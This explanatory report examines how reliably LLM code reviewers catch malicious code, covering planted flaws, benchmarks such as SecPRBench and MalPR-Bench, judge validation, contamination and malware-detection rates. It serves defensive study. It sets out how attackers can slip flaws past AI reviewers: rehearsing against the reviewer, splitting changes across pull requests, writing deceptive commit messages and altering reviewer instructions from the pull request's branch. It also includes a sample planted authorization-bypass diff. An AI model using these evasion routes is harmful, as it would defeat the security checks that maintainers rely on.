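# How reliably LLM code reviewers catch malicious code, and how detection differs between stronger and cheaper models

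## What does an LLM code reviewer do, and what counts as malicious code?

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before the change takes effect. On GitHub and similar hosting sites the change arrives as a pull request: a proposed set of changes to a code repository, which the project's maintainers can merge, send back or refuse. An LLM reviewer is a large language model, with its prompt and tools, that does some of this reading and then reports problems or gives a verdict. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer reviewers that look for vulnerabilities before the merge, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*

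Companies use LLM reviewers largely because there is too much code for people to read carefully. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that monthly commits (saved changes) rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026, while merged pull requests approached 130 million a month. AI coding assistants write a growing share of this code. Much of what companies want from an LLM reviewer is ordinary bug-catching. They also want it for security, because a contributor, or someone using a contributor's stolen account, may submit code meant to do harm, and a reviewer that doesn't get tired might stop it.

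### One review, step by step

A pull request contains a diff, which lists the lines the change adds, removes or alters, and a title and description in which the author explains the purpose of the change. Depending on its settings, an LLM reviewer runs when the author opens the pull request, each time the author pushes new commits, or when somebody requests a review.

The reviewer receives the diff, the description and usually a copy of the repository. Yang and colleagues write this input as (S, Δ, m), where S is the snapshot of the repository, Δ is the diff and m is the author's message. The review is Y = A(S, Δ, m), where A is the whole reviewer.

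S matters because the diff alone is often not enough to reveal a flaw. In one of their cases, a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, made the runtime expect one kind of table index, while a caller that the change did not touch kept passing another. A reviewer has to find that caller to see the flaw. Many reviewers therefore work in a loop. The model requests a file or a search for a function name, the harness (the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and working loop) returns the text, and the model either requests more or writes its review.

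Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product that runs several agents at once over the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks the candidate problems against how the code behaves. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

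An LLM code reviewer returns a list of findings, a verdict, or both. A good finding locates the faulty code and explains what triggers the fault, which operation then becomes unsafe, and which security condition fails. The verdict is the decision to approve or block the code. A reviewer can block code for the wrong reason, so its measured reliability can depend on whether a test scores findings or verdicts.

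Most of what the reviewer reads comes from the person whose code it is checking. In the threat model of Chen and colleagues, the author controls the diff, the title, the description, and every comment, document and test that the pull request adds or changes. The defender controls only the earlier state of the repository and the review system itself. Real products can give the author more control. GitHub says its reviewer, Copilot code review, takes custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that developers can try out new instructions in the same pull request. A hostile author could presumably change the reviewer's instructions in the same way. Copilot also skips some files, including package.json, which lists the outside packages a JavaScript project depends on.

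### Where the review happens

The same model can review code at quite different stages of the software lifecycle, and its mistakes are more serious at some stages than at others.

In the least restrictive setup, the reviewer only leaves comments, which a developer who disagrees can ignore. Anthropic's reviewer always reports a neutral result to GitHub, so it never blocks a merge by itself. Copilot's reviews do not count toward a repository's required approvals by default.

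A review can also determine whether a change may be merged. Teams that use Anthropic's product can set up their own build system to block a merge if the review reports any serious findings. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that satisfies the repository's approval rule, just as a colleague's would. The feature is in public preview and off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and any new commit cancels the approval.

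Other systems read the code after the merge and alert a security team. The monitoring company Datadog runs one called BewAIre, which Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It takes pull requests merged to the default branch, adds details such as the author and the type of repository, and has a model classify each change as benign or malicious. An engineer investigates the alerts. Developers don't have to wait for the review, but any malicious code is already in the repository by the time the security team is alerted.

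The last place is the package registry, from which other people's programs download finished code. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, now scans each new package before anyone can install it, then publishes it, holds it for manual review or blocks it. GitHub's announcement, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), does not specify whether the scan uses a language model. The defence company Helsing does use one to vet outside packages before its engineers may use them. According to its *AI-assisted vetting of software packages*, a small classifier trained on malware picks out suspicious packages, a large language model examines those, and a security engineer makes the final decision. Unlike a pull-request reviewer, a package scanner often sees a whole package with no diff and no stated purpose, and it does not have to assess how a change fits into somebody else's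 program.

### Three kinds of harmful code

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994), the classic classification of security flaws by origin, separates intentional flaws from inadvertent ones. For LLM review, the intentional flaws need to be divided further by whether a competent reader could tell that the code is malicious.

Openly malicious code contains its harmful action in its own text. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious packages as ones in which adversaries intentionally embed harmful functionality. Its example is a 75-line Python package with a snippet that sends data about the user's directories to the attacker. MITRE, the organisation behind a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a developer whose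 code mails customers' credit card numbers to the developer's own address. Attackers often obfuscate such code, but anyone who decodes it can still find the harmful action. In the tj-actions compromise, for example, an encoded script stole secrets from build machines. MITRE also warns that one or two lines can hold a serious attack.

A planted flaw is a deliberate vulnerability that could pass for an ordinary change or a mistake. The code steals nothing by itself, but an attacker can exploit it later. Wu and Lu (2021), of the University of Minnesota, called such changes "hypocrite commits" in a paper about introducing them into open-source software. They withdrew the paper because they had involved the Linux kernel community without its consent. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) instead plant flaws in copies of ten real repositories and confirm each with a working exploit.

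SecPRBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, contains 265 cases of accidental vulnerabilities from the histories of nine projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Nearly all are changes that introduced a vulnerability by mistake, and a few are attempted fixes that left one in place. In one Firefox flaw the paper describes, a compromised child process could cause its more privileged parent process to send it an unintentionally powerful handle, which let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox.

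A benchmark may label code malicious without establishing that anyone intended harm. In MalPR-Bench, the test set of Chen and colleagues, the label means that a pull request introduces a vulnerability or leaves one exploitable, regardless of motive. This is a reasonable thing to test, but none of the 89 pull requests with this label comes from a record of attacks. Of these, 33 are incomplete repairs from project histories, 12 are previously unknown vulnerabilities in production code, and 44 are cases that the researchers made by withholding or reversing part of a published fix.

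### A planted flaw in six lines

In an invented example, a web application shows customers their invoices, and a contributor sends a pull request with the description "Move invoice lookup into a shared helper. No change in behaviour."

```diff
+def load_invoice(invoice_id):
+    return Invoice.objects.get(id=invoice_id)
+
 def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
-    invoice = Invoice.objects.get(id=invoice_id)
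-    if invoice.owner_id != request.user.id:
-        raise PermissionDenied
+    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
     return render_invoice(invoice)
```

The old function showed an invoice only if the logged-in user owned it. The new one shows the invoice without checking. A customer viewing invoice 1041 can now change the number in the address bar to 1042 and read another customer's invoice. Tests in which customers open their own invoices still pass.

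This type of flaw is common. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses has an entry for it, and *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), lists 3,473 vulnerabilities under that entry. In one from June 2026, in the database tool NocoDB, someone with a low-privilege token and an attachment's path could read files belonging to other workspaces because the code never checked who owned them.

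Did the contributor mean it? Perhaps the author believed that another layer of the application already checked ownership, or accepted a coding assistant's rewrite without looking closely. Or perhaps the author wants to read other people's invoices. All three stories produce the same S, the same Δ and the same m, so A(S, Δ, m) cannot differ between them except by chance. A better model does not help with this, since the information is not in the input. In terms of probability, with x for everything the reviewer reads:

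P(planted | x) / P(mistake | x) = [P(x | planted) / P(x | mistake)] × [P(planted) / P(mistake)]

The text of a change can only affect the first factor on the right. When code mails card numbers to its developer, that factor is enormous, because hardly anyone writes such code by mistake. Landwehr and colleagues make the same point about Trojan horses, programs that pose as something useful. Someone planting a flaw tries to bring the factor down to about one. The reviewer then has to rely on the second factor, which depends on facts outside the change, such as who the author is and what that account has done before. Datadog gives its model some of these facts, but they help little when an attacker has taken over a trusted maintainer's account.

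The reviewer does not need to know whether the check was removed on purpose, because it has to be restored either way. Chen and colleagues therefore have the reviewer treat everything the author supplies as untrusted, including the assurance that behaviour has not changed. This also means that the question in the prompt matters. The code above is enough to answer "Does this change introduce a vulnerability?" but not "Is this change malicious?", to which a model could reasonably reply that the change looks like a careless tidy-up.

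The example is also easy in one respect, because the deleted check is visible in the diff. Suppose the contributor had instead added a new page for downloading invoices as PDFs, without an ownership check. No single line would show the flaw, so the reviewer would have to notice that the existing invoice page has a check that the new one lacks. Chen and colleagues classify the deletion of a guard as a "present-type" defect and the failure to add one as "absence-type".

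### Accidental flaws as a stand-in

Much of the best evidence about LLM reviewers comes from accidental vulnerabilities, largely because there is so little evidence from malicious code. Datadog's engineers found no existing collection of malicious pull requests, so they assembled their own by hand, partly from simulated attacks. Accidental vulnerabilities, by contrast, come with public records, later fixes and often a program that triggers the flaw. Automatic checks were enough to validate 217 of the 265 cases in SecPRBench, mostly by running such a program on the code before the change, after the change and after the fix.

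Evidence about accidental flaws applies to malicious code to the extent that the flaws are the same. If a reviewer cannot see that a missing ownership check exposes invoices when a developer forgot the check, there is no reason to expect it to see this when an attacker left the check out. It is less certain how closely real malicious code resembles ordinary mistakes. According to a note in MITRE's catalogue, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, it is suspected that "regular" weaknesses can often describe malicious code, but nobody has investigated this closely.

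The larger difficulty is that attackers choose which flaws to submit. A test on accidental flaws estimates how often a reviewer catches mistakes that developers happened to make, that got past review at the time, and that somebody later found and reported. An attacker wants a flaw that the reviewer is unlikely to catch, and can look for one by running the same commercial reviewer in private and submitting only what it passes. This is practical, since Wang and colleagues used earlier feedback from a reviewer in devising eight of their 208 attacks.

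The attacker also writes the commit message m and can word it to make a dangerous line look natural, whereas an honest message may be vague or mistaken but isn't written to deceive. The attacker can also split the change across several pull requests, usually two or three in PRWeaver, that do no harm until the last one is merged. The researchers kept an attack only if removing any single piece made the exploit fail.

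However, malicious flaws may be easier to catch in some ways, because an attacker needs a flaw that is reachable and worth exploiting, in code they have a plausible reason to touch. This may force a cruder change than the obscure memory errors that browser developers make by accident. The detection rate for malicious flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for accidental ones, though it is probably lower when a skilled attacker can rehearse. In 1994, Landwehr and colleagues similarly suspected that more human code review and testing would reduce accidental flaws but would be much less likely to help against malicious ones. They offered this as a reason to collect data, not as a finding.

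### What "stronger" and "cheaper" mean

A model's tier is its place in its vendor's range at a given time: flagship, middle, or small and cheap. Anthropic's Opus models rank above its Sonnet models and cost more to run. Yang and colleagues used both to build their benchmark. Sonnet 5 did most of the drafting of the flaw descriptions, and Opus 5.5 judged whether reviewers had found the flaws. Google's Gemma 3, which anyone can download, comes in versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). "Frontier model" is a looser term. The eight that Yang and colleagues tested include Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol and models from several other vendors, and they are not all equally strong.

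Whether a model counts as stronger or cheaper depends on the date. Helsing's account counts Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship in 2025, among the bigger models, but a cheap model from late 2026 may well be a better reviewer. Comparing an old flagship with a new small model mostly measures a year of progress. Measuring what a higher price buys requires comparing models that were on sale at the same time, preferably from the same vendor and in the same harness.

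Buyers often cannot see which tier of model reviews their code. Copilot code review offers two effort levels. Lite uses roughly $0.05 to $1 of credits per review, and Balanced, the default, sends the pull request to a "higher-reasoning model" for $0.25 to $5. GitHub chooses the models for both levels and does not let customers switch them, so a test of Copilot measures the product as it was on the day of the test.

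## When does a review count as having caught the flaw?

Most tests of LLM reviewers report some combination of three rates, all computed from the same four counts. The table gives these counts for Chen and colleagues' own reviewer, PRGuard, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| | Blocked | Not blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 43 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 63 |
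| Benign controls | 5 (false positives, FP) | 45 (true negatives, TN) | 50 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless changes that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful.

Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 43/63 = 68%

False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 5/50 = 10%

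Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 43/48 = 90%

Some papers combine precision and the detection rate into an F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is 0.77 here. Precision and F1 both depend on the base rate, which is the share of changes that are harmful. More than half are harmful in this test, and the same reviewer would have much lower precision in a repository where hardly any are.

A detection rate is of little use on its own, since a reviewer that blocks everything scores 100%. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) measured models' bias toward calling code vulnerable or safe, using accidental flaws in the Linux kernel and the repaired versions of the same code. They subtracted each model's accuracy on safe code from its accuracy on vulnerable code. The result ranged from −85.5 points, for a model that called nearly everything safe, to +94.8, for one that called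 nearly everything vulnerable. No model's overall accuracy exceeded 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The detection rate also depends on what the testers count as a catch. PRGuard blocked 43 of the 63 harmful changes (68%), but it correctly described the flaw in 54 (86%), including some that it did not block. In 41 (65%), it did both and supported the description with the right code.

### A correct verdict can hide a wrong diagnosis

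MalPR-Bench, the test set these figures come from, has 89 malicious pull requests and 50 benign controls, and it scores verdict and diagnosis separately. For each malicious pull request, the researchers wrote down the target vulnerability, the descriptions they would accept and the evidence a review must give, and froze this rubric before grading. Each review then gets four scores of 0 or 1:

- V (verdict) is 1 if the reviewer blocks the change.
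- I (identification) is 1 if the review states which behaviour is affected, which security condition is missing or broken, and what follows. "Authorization issue" is too vague.
- E (evidence) is 1 if I is 1 and the review supports the diagnosis with the right facts and code locations.
- A (attributable block) is 1 only if the other three are, or A = V ∧ I ∧ E.

In one case, a pull request to an automation platform let users resume a paused run of an AI agent by sending the run's identifier. Code elsewhere in the repository looked up the run without checking that it belonged to the user's project, so a user with the identifier of another project's run could resume it and read its conversation. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked the pull request because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. Its verdict was correct, but a developer who fixed only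 the reported problem could have merged the real flaw.

Chen and colleagues ran CodeRabbit and PRGuard, this time with the open-weight model DeepSeek v4-pro, on 31 of the malicious cases. They counted a CodeRabbit review as a block if it contained an actionable security finding rated critical or major.

| | V | I | E | A | V, check missing | I, check missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | 22/31 | 22/31 | 20/31 | 19/31 | 9/14 | 9/14 |
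| CodeRabbit | 24/31 | 16/31 | 16/31 | 16/31 | 9/14 | 3/14 |

CodeRabbit blocked two more changes than PRGuard but identified six fewer targets. The last two columns cover the 14 cases in which the code lacked a necessary check. Both reviewers blocked nine of these, but CodeRabbit identified the missing check in only three. CodeQL, a conventional scanner that runs prewritten queries over code, had queries applicable to 21 of the 31 cases and identified none of the targets. Its one blocking finding was about something else.

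However, PRGuard is the researchers' own tool, and 12 of the 31 cases are vulnerabilities it had surfaced in an earlier run with GPT-5.5. Those 12 cases favour PRGuard heavily and account for its whole lead in identification. On the other 19, subtracting the published counts gives 12 blocks for PRGuard and 14 for CodeRabbit. Both identified 12 targets, but CodeRabbit had 12 attributable blocks to PRGuard's 9.

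So the comparison is weak evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer, but stronger evidence that verdicts can mislead, because the 12 vulnerabilities are real and the researchers wrote a working exploit for each. CodeRabbit blocked ten of them, six for the wrong reason. On the other 19 cases, only two of its 14 blocks were for the wrong reason, so how often this happens varies a lot with the flaws tested.

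A reviewer can also identify the flaw without blocking the change. On 37 cases made by reversing security fixes, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 identified every target flaw but blocked only 26 of the changes. Its verdicts also changed more often than its identification scores in a rerun on 44 malicious pull requests. With GPT-5.5, 8 verdicts and 2 identification scores changed, and with DeepSeek, 11 verdicts and 3 scores changed.

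Naming the right file is not enough either. In Yang and colleagues' tests on accidental flaws, most misses were reports that named the right file but described the wrong problem. The researchers also had the models review versions of the same changes with the flaw repaired. If any finding in the right file counted as a detection, 75% of those reviews would have been credited with catching a flaw that was no longer there.

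A review can name the right kind of flaw through faulty reasoning. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give the example of a use-after-free, where a program uses memory it has already released. The code removes an entry from a cache, releases its memory, and then writes the entry's name to a log. An out-of-date comment suggests that the removal itself releases the memory. A model that relies on the comment correctly answers "use-after-free" but points to the wrong line, and the log statement stays broken.

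To measure such errors, Hu and colleagues had six models fill in a structured record of each variable, operation and change of state, which a program could mostly check against the source code. Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones, so a correct verdict was no sign of better reasoning. For example, 39% of the records in each group contained a wrong change of state. Some of the errors were record-keeping lapses that might not mislead a developer, and the models saw only short pieces of C and C++ code.

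How much a wrong diagnosis matters depends on what people do after the reviewer blocks a change. If a security engineer then examines the whole change, the wrong diagnosis may only waste time. If the author fixes the reported problem and resubmits, the real flaw could pass the next review, and a malicious author can look cooperative throughout. The diagnosis matters less for openly malicious code, since people usually reject the entire package or change. For planted flaws, I is usually the most informative score, because a reviewer can reach the right verdict by luck.

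### Where the test cases come from

To know whether a reviewer caught a flaw, testers first need code they know is flawed. They get it in four main ways.

The easiest way to create a test flaw is to reverse a published security fix, removing the protection it added. The original fix then serves as a matching benign control. Chen and colleagues started from 3,688 security advisories published in 2025 and ended with 37 reversed fixes, plus seven fixes applied with one check left out. Reversed fixes are good for testing whether a reviewer notices that a protection has been removed, but like the invoice example, they tend to be easy because the diff shows the deleted check. PRGuard identified all 37 reversed fixes with either model, but only three of the seven fixes with a check left out, and 12 to 14 of the 19 incomplete repairs taken from project histories. A high detection rate on reversed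 fixes is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will catch flaws with less obvious diffs.

Real commits that introduced bugs make more realistic test cases, because developers wrote them for ordinary reasons and the flaw lies among unrelated work. The median change in Yang and colleagues' SecPRBench covers 173 lines in four files. Such cases are laborious to collect because an advisory usually identifies the fix, not the change that introduced the flaw. Yang and colleagues went through more than 7,000 raw records, some of them duplicates, to get 265 cases.

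Airbnb did something similar with its own code in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), starting from flaws reported by outside researchers, penetration testers and company engineers. A language model proposed the pull request that had introduced each flaw, and a person confirmed it. This produced only 40 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for one model's detection rate of 52.5% is wide, from 37.5% to 67.1%.

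Cases from real code history contain no deception, and the way they are selected can remove patterns that attackers would use. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri excluded any vulnerability that needed changes in several pull requests, because they could not attribute it to a single one. This removes the pattern that PRWeaver's split attacks use.

These cases also can't establish precision, since nobody knows every flaw in the code. In a related test on existing code at Airbnb, the known flaw exposed private messages through one endpoint. The model instead reported eight findings about missing permission checks on five related endpoints. This counted as a miss, although all eight findings may have been real. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri sensibly do not count such findings as false positives, but their test therefore measures only recall.

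Researchers have more control when they plant the flaws themselves. Wang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write each flaw in PRWeaver along with an exploit. They kept a flaw only if the exploit failed on the original code, the exploit worked on the altered code, and the project's own tests still passed. This is strong proof that the flaw is real, and it doesn't rely on any model's opinion. They could then present the same flaw in one pull request or several and measure the difference.

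Results on planted flaws don't measure how often reviewers would catch the flaws that human attackers choose. A language model designed the flaws in this test, and four of the six reviewers ran on models from the same vendor. It is unclear whether this made the flaws easier or harder for them to spot. Two people checked that each case was plausible, and they initially agreed on 94%, but plausible cases may not be typical of real attacks. The set is also narrow, since 195 of its 208 attacks are in Python projects.

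Of the four sources, only real malware was written with real intent to harm. Ryan and colleagues used 370 malicious Python packages in which earlier researchers had labelled the lines responsible, so they could test whether a model named the malicious behaviour as well as whether it flagged the package. But collections of malware contain only what somebody has caught, and the median package here has only 36 lines. To match the malicious packages in length, the researchers chose short benign ones, none longer than 260 lines. Their yes-or-no test produced thousands of responses because they tried many models and settings, but it used only 10 malicious files and 93 benign ones. Missing one malicious file in a run therefore lowers a model's detection rate by ten percentage points. Results on such short, self-contained files are also weak evidence of how models review pull requests.

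### Checking the LLM judge

An exploit can prove that a flaw exists, but not that a review describes it. There are often thousands of reviews to check, so researchers usually have an LLM judge decide whether each one matches a description of the target flaw. The reported detection rate therefore includes the judge's errors.

Chen and colleagues had two LLMs grade the reviews without being told which system had written each one. Two people settled every disagreement between the graders together and checked some of the agreements. This procedure is fairly careful, but because the two people decided jointly, we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with each other.

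Opus 5.5, the judge in Yang and colleagues' test, had to first write three to six conditions that distinguish the target flaw from similar bugs, then check whether any finding met them, and finally confirm that the flaw was still present in the code. A second judge, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The researchers also audited 50 reports by hand, with help from a language model. Among these, they upheld all 25 verdicts on which the judges agreed and sided with Opus in 21 of the 25 disagreements.

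This evidence is good but limited. A perfect score on 25 random cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, and two models from one vendor could share the same mistakes. Opus 5.5 also graded its own reviews, but that seems to have made little difference. Replacing Sonnet with Opus as judge changed seven verdicts on Opus's reviews, four in its favour and three against.

Other tests have weaker checks. In PRWeaver the judge is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is also one of the models under review. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of reviews for comparison, but the paper gives no figure for how often the judge agreed with them. (It does report a high agreement statistic, a kappa of 0.87, but this concerns which attacks to admit to the benchmark.)

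At Airbnb the judge was GPT-5.5, again one of the models being tested, and the researchers had not validated it against human labels at scale. Its possible verdicts were yes, no and unknown, and only yes counted as a detection. It returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet 4.6's 40 reviews and for one of GPT-5.5's. If all seven had been detections, Sonnet would have had 20 out of 40 instead of 13, almost level with GPT-5.5's 21. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how a judge that has trouble classifying reviews in one model's style could create most of an apparent gap between models.

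Another way to check a judge is to plant errors for it to find. Hu and colleagues introduced errors into structured records of a model's reasoning and asked three LLM judges to audit them. When the error was in the sequence of steps behind a use-after-free diagnosis, GPT-4.1 caught it in 16% of the altered records, DeepSeek-V3 in 73% and Mistral Large in all of them. DeepSeek-V3 also reported this kind of error in 35% of records where the researchers had altered something else.

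The judges also did badly on ordinary prose. When asked for an overall assessment of a free-form explanation, they found no error in 87% of the cases where the structured check had found one. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the models wrote the prose and the structured record separately, and an error in one may not appear in the other. All three judges are also old models as of late 2026. Checking a review against a known answer is easier than auditing reasoning without one, which is one reason to trust the Yang and Chen results more than these figures might suggest.

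### Flaws the model may have met in training

Most test cases come from public code with public fixes. If a model's training data included the advisory or the fix, the model may identify the flaw from that data instead of by analyzing the code. This problem, called contamination, would make a test overstate how well the model catches malicious code, because an attacker's new flaw has no published fix.

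There is clear evidence of the effect in bug repair, a neighbouring task. *BenchChecker* (2026) examines two popular bug-repair benchmarks and finds signs that every closed model it analysed had been trained on the repositories involved. Those models did significantly worse on the samples that remained after decontamination. But a model repairing a bug only has to reproduce a memorised patch, whereas a reviewer has to connect what it has memorised to an earlier version of the code, without being told that anything is wrong.

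Evidence from vulnerability detection is more mixed. Zibaeirad and Vieira compared kernel flaws from before 2025 with newer ones and found no measurable advantage from exposure in training. One reason is that public datasets often list a vulnerability without the vulnerable function, so 84% of the samples that looked contaminated offered nothing useful to memorise. But the models they tested scored close to chance, so their scores had little room to fall on the newer flaws. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports finding no material from PrimeVul, a widely used vulnerability dataset, in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but vendors also train on private data, which outsiders cannot search.

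Researchers can also test for memorisation directly. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of models that filter false alarms from conventional scanners, reports a test in which three models saw only the names of test files and had to say which were vulnerable. They scored between 49.8% and 51.6%, no better than guessing. This rules out memorised labels attached to file names, but a model could still recognise the code itself. A stronger check in the same study used flaws fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ends. The agent still reached an F1 score of 95.5%.

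Yang and colleagues tested for contamination in code review by comparing detection rates on flaws fixed before and after each model's training cutoff, adjusting for project and type of bug. Four of the five models they could test did worse on the newer flaws, by 6.5 to 9.7 percentage points, and GPT-6 sol did 2.6 points better. Every confidence interval included zero, so the results are consistent with no contamination and with a substantial amount. They could not test Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6, two of the strongest models in the study, because the benchmark has no fixes from after June 2026, when both models' training data ends.

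Private cases like Airbnb's largely avoid the problem. Newly planted flaws like those in PRWeaver do too, even though models may know the surrounding projects well. Tests that reverse a published fix are the most exposed to it, because the fix contains the exact lines that the test removed.

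## How often do models recognise openly malicious packages?

Language models recognise most openly malicious packages. In a 2026 test, cheap models caught about 90 to 95% of malicious files of ordinary length and rarely flagged a harmless one. They did much worse on very long files. Other tests show that models are less reliable at describing what the code does.

Openly malicious packages are easier to catch than planted flaws, partly because most attackers make little effort to hide. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, examined 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages and found no evasion technique in 80.3% of them. About two thirds collected information about the victim's machine and sent it to the attacker.

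### Results on recent malware

*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, cheap models: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.6 Luna, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers collected 4,884 JavaScript files from npm packages that appeared between January 2025 and July 2026, half of them malicious, and removed repeats from the same attack campaign. They used one short prompt to ask the model to rate each file's maliciousness from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for flagging it. The last column below covers the 512 files longer than 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

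| Model | Detection rate, all files | False-positive rate, all files | Detection rate, long files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 92.8% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.7% | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 0.0% | 65.7% |

Excluding the long files, these figures give detection rates of about 95%, 95% and 90%. The test is somewhat easier than real scanning because the researchers gave the model the file that held the malicious code, whereas a registry scanner has to find that file among the others in the package.

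Some of this malware may have been in the models' training data. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affected detection by two older models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. It compared their results on packages from before May 2024 with those on 260 malicious packages that appeared after January 2025, when both models were already out. On Python packages, DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 96.9% to 92.6% and GPT-4o's from 97.0% to 91.0%. On JavaScript packages, DeepSeek's rose from 88.9% to 92.5% and GPT-4o's fell from 91.9% to 90.4%. Memorisation may therefore add a few points to some results, but it can't account for most of the detections.

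### The same model can do well or badly

In Ryan and colleagues' study of 13 models, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Twelve of the models are open-weight, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, and the other is GPT-4.1, a proprietary OpenAI model from 2025. The corpus has 370 malicious and 3,700 benign packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python. Testing every model in every setting on the full corpus would have taken 793,650 responses, so the yes-or-no test used a sample of 103 files, ten of them malicious.

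Ryan and colleagues tried five ways of prompting:

- Zero-shot prompting asks the question without examples.
- Few-shot prompting adds some worked examples.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason in steps before it answers.
- Self-consistency runs several chains of thought and takes the most common answer.
- Tree-of-thoughts has the model explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the bad ones.

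They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Averaged over all these settings, F1 scores, which combine precision and the detection rate, ranged from 0.40 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. A model that flagged all 103 files in this sample would score 0.18.

Most errors were false alarms. Precision was below 0.5 in 51% of configurations, while the detection rate was below 0.5 in only 1.6%. Few-shot prompting was by far the worst strategy, with a mean F1 of 0.23 against 0.74 for zero-shot. With few-shot prompts, 11 of the 12 open models scored between 0.14 and 0.22, about what they would get by flagging nearly everything. Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 1.00 with zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts and 0.15 with tree-of-thoughts.

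The conclusion about prompts seems sound, but the ranking of models is unreliable. With self-consistency, Qwen3 Coder scored 0.00 at the lowest temperature and 1.00 at the highest, which may reflect a failure to produce usable answers more than a change in judgement. Four models reached 1.00 in at least one configuration, but the best of 15 tries on ten malicious files is bound to be high.

A much larger test found a similar effect. Guo and colleagues ran two npm detectors on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI has the model write an initial report, challenge it, and then write a final one. IntelGuard retrieves examples of known malware from a knowledge base and has the model compare the new code with them. SocketAI caught 44.4% of the malicious packages and IntelGuard 93.8%, both with precision of about 98%. According to the researchers, SocketAI's self-criticism step led the model to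 reverse correct detections, and a limit of 20 files per package made it miss some malicious code.

The 44.4% is not a reliable measure of SocketAI's usual performance, because Guo and colleagues had to rebuild the tool from its published description. The original tests gave 99% precision and an F1 score of 97% on 5,115 npm packages, according to the *MOLOT System Card* (2026). SocketAI was also designed when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raised too many false alarms if asked for a verdict in a single call, which is less of a problem now. In Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' full set, a similar three-stage pipeline cost roughly 5 to 17 times as much as a single call and caught fewer malicious files with two of the three models.

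### Saying what the code does

To judge a package correctly, a model needs to notice only one malicious thing. Ryan and colleagues' second task, which used all 370 malicious packages, was more demanding. The packages' labels assign each suspicious feature to one of 47 "indicators", such as running a shell command or sending files to an outside address, which are grouped into seven categories.

Weighting each label by how often it occurs, the models scored an F1 of 0.69 for naming the right categories and 0.48 for naming the right indicators. When a model named an indicator, it was right about 70% of the time, but the models found only 41% of the indicators that were there. (These figures come from 50,892 responses. The researchers had requested 73,150 and had to discard the rest because of timeouts, errors or unusable formatting.)

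| Often missed | Share missed | Often invented | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that adds words to a popular package's name | 97.2% | Code that runs at installation | 12,109 |
| Module loaded dynamically | 97.0% | Downloader for a malicious payload | 10,554 |
| Decoy functionality | 87.9% | Downloader for a malicious binary | 7,004 |
| Suppressed error messages | 81.3% | Suspicious network connection | 5,700 |

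Ryan and colleagues attribute the misses to a lack of context. For example, a model can't recognise an imitation of a popular package's name without knowing which packages are popular, or a decoy without working out why the package's author included a feature that runs as documented. Their explanation is plausible for those indicators but not for dynamic module loading, which is visible in the code. Models were much better at spotting shell commands, missing 29% of them.

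The invented indicators mostly involve code that is common in both malware and ordinary software. Installation files and network requests are normal, but the models often reported an install-time attack when a package had an installation file, or a malicious downloader when it made a network request. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models match keywords instead of tracing what the program does. Their results fit that explanation, but they did not test it directly.

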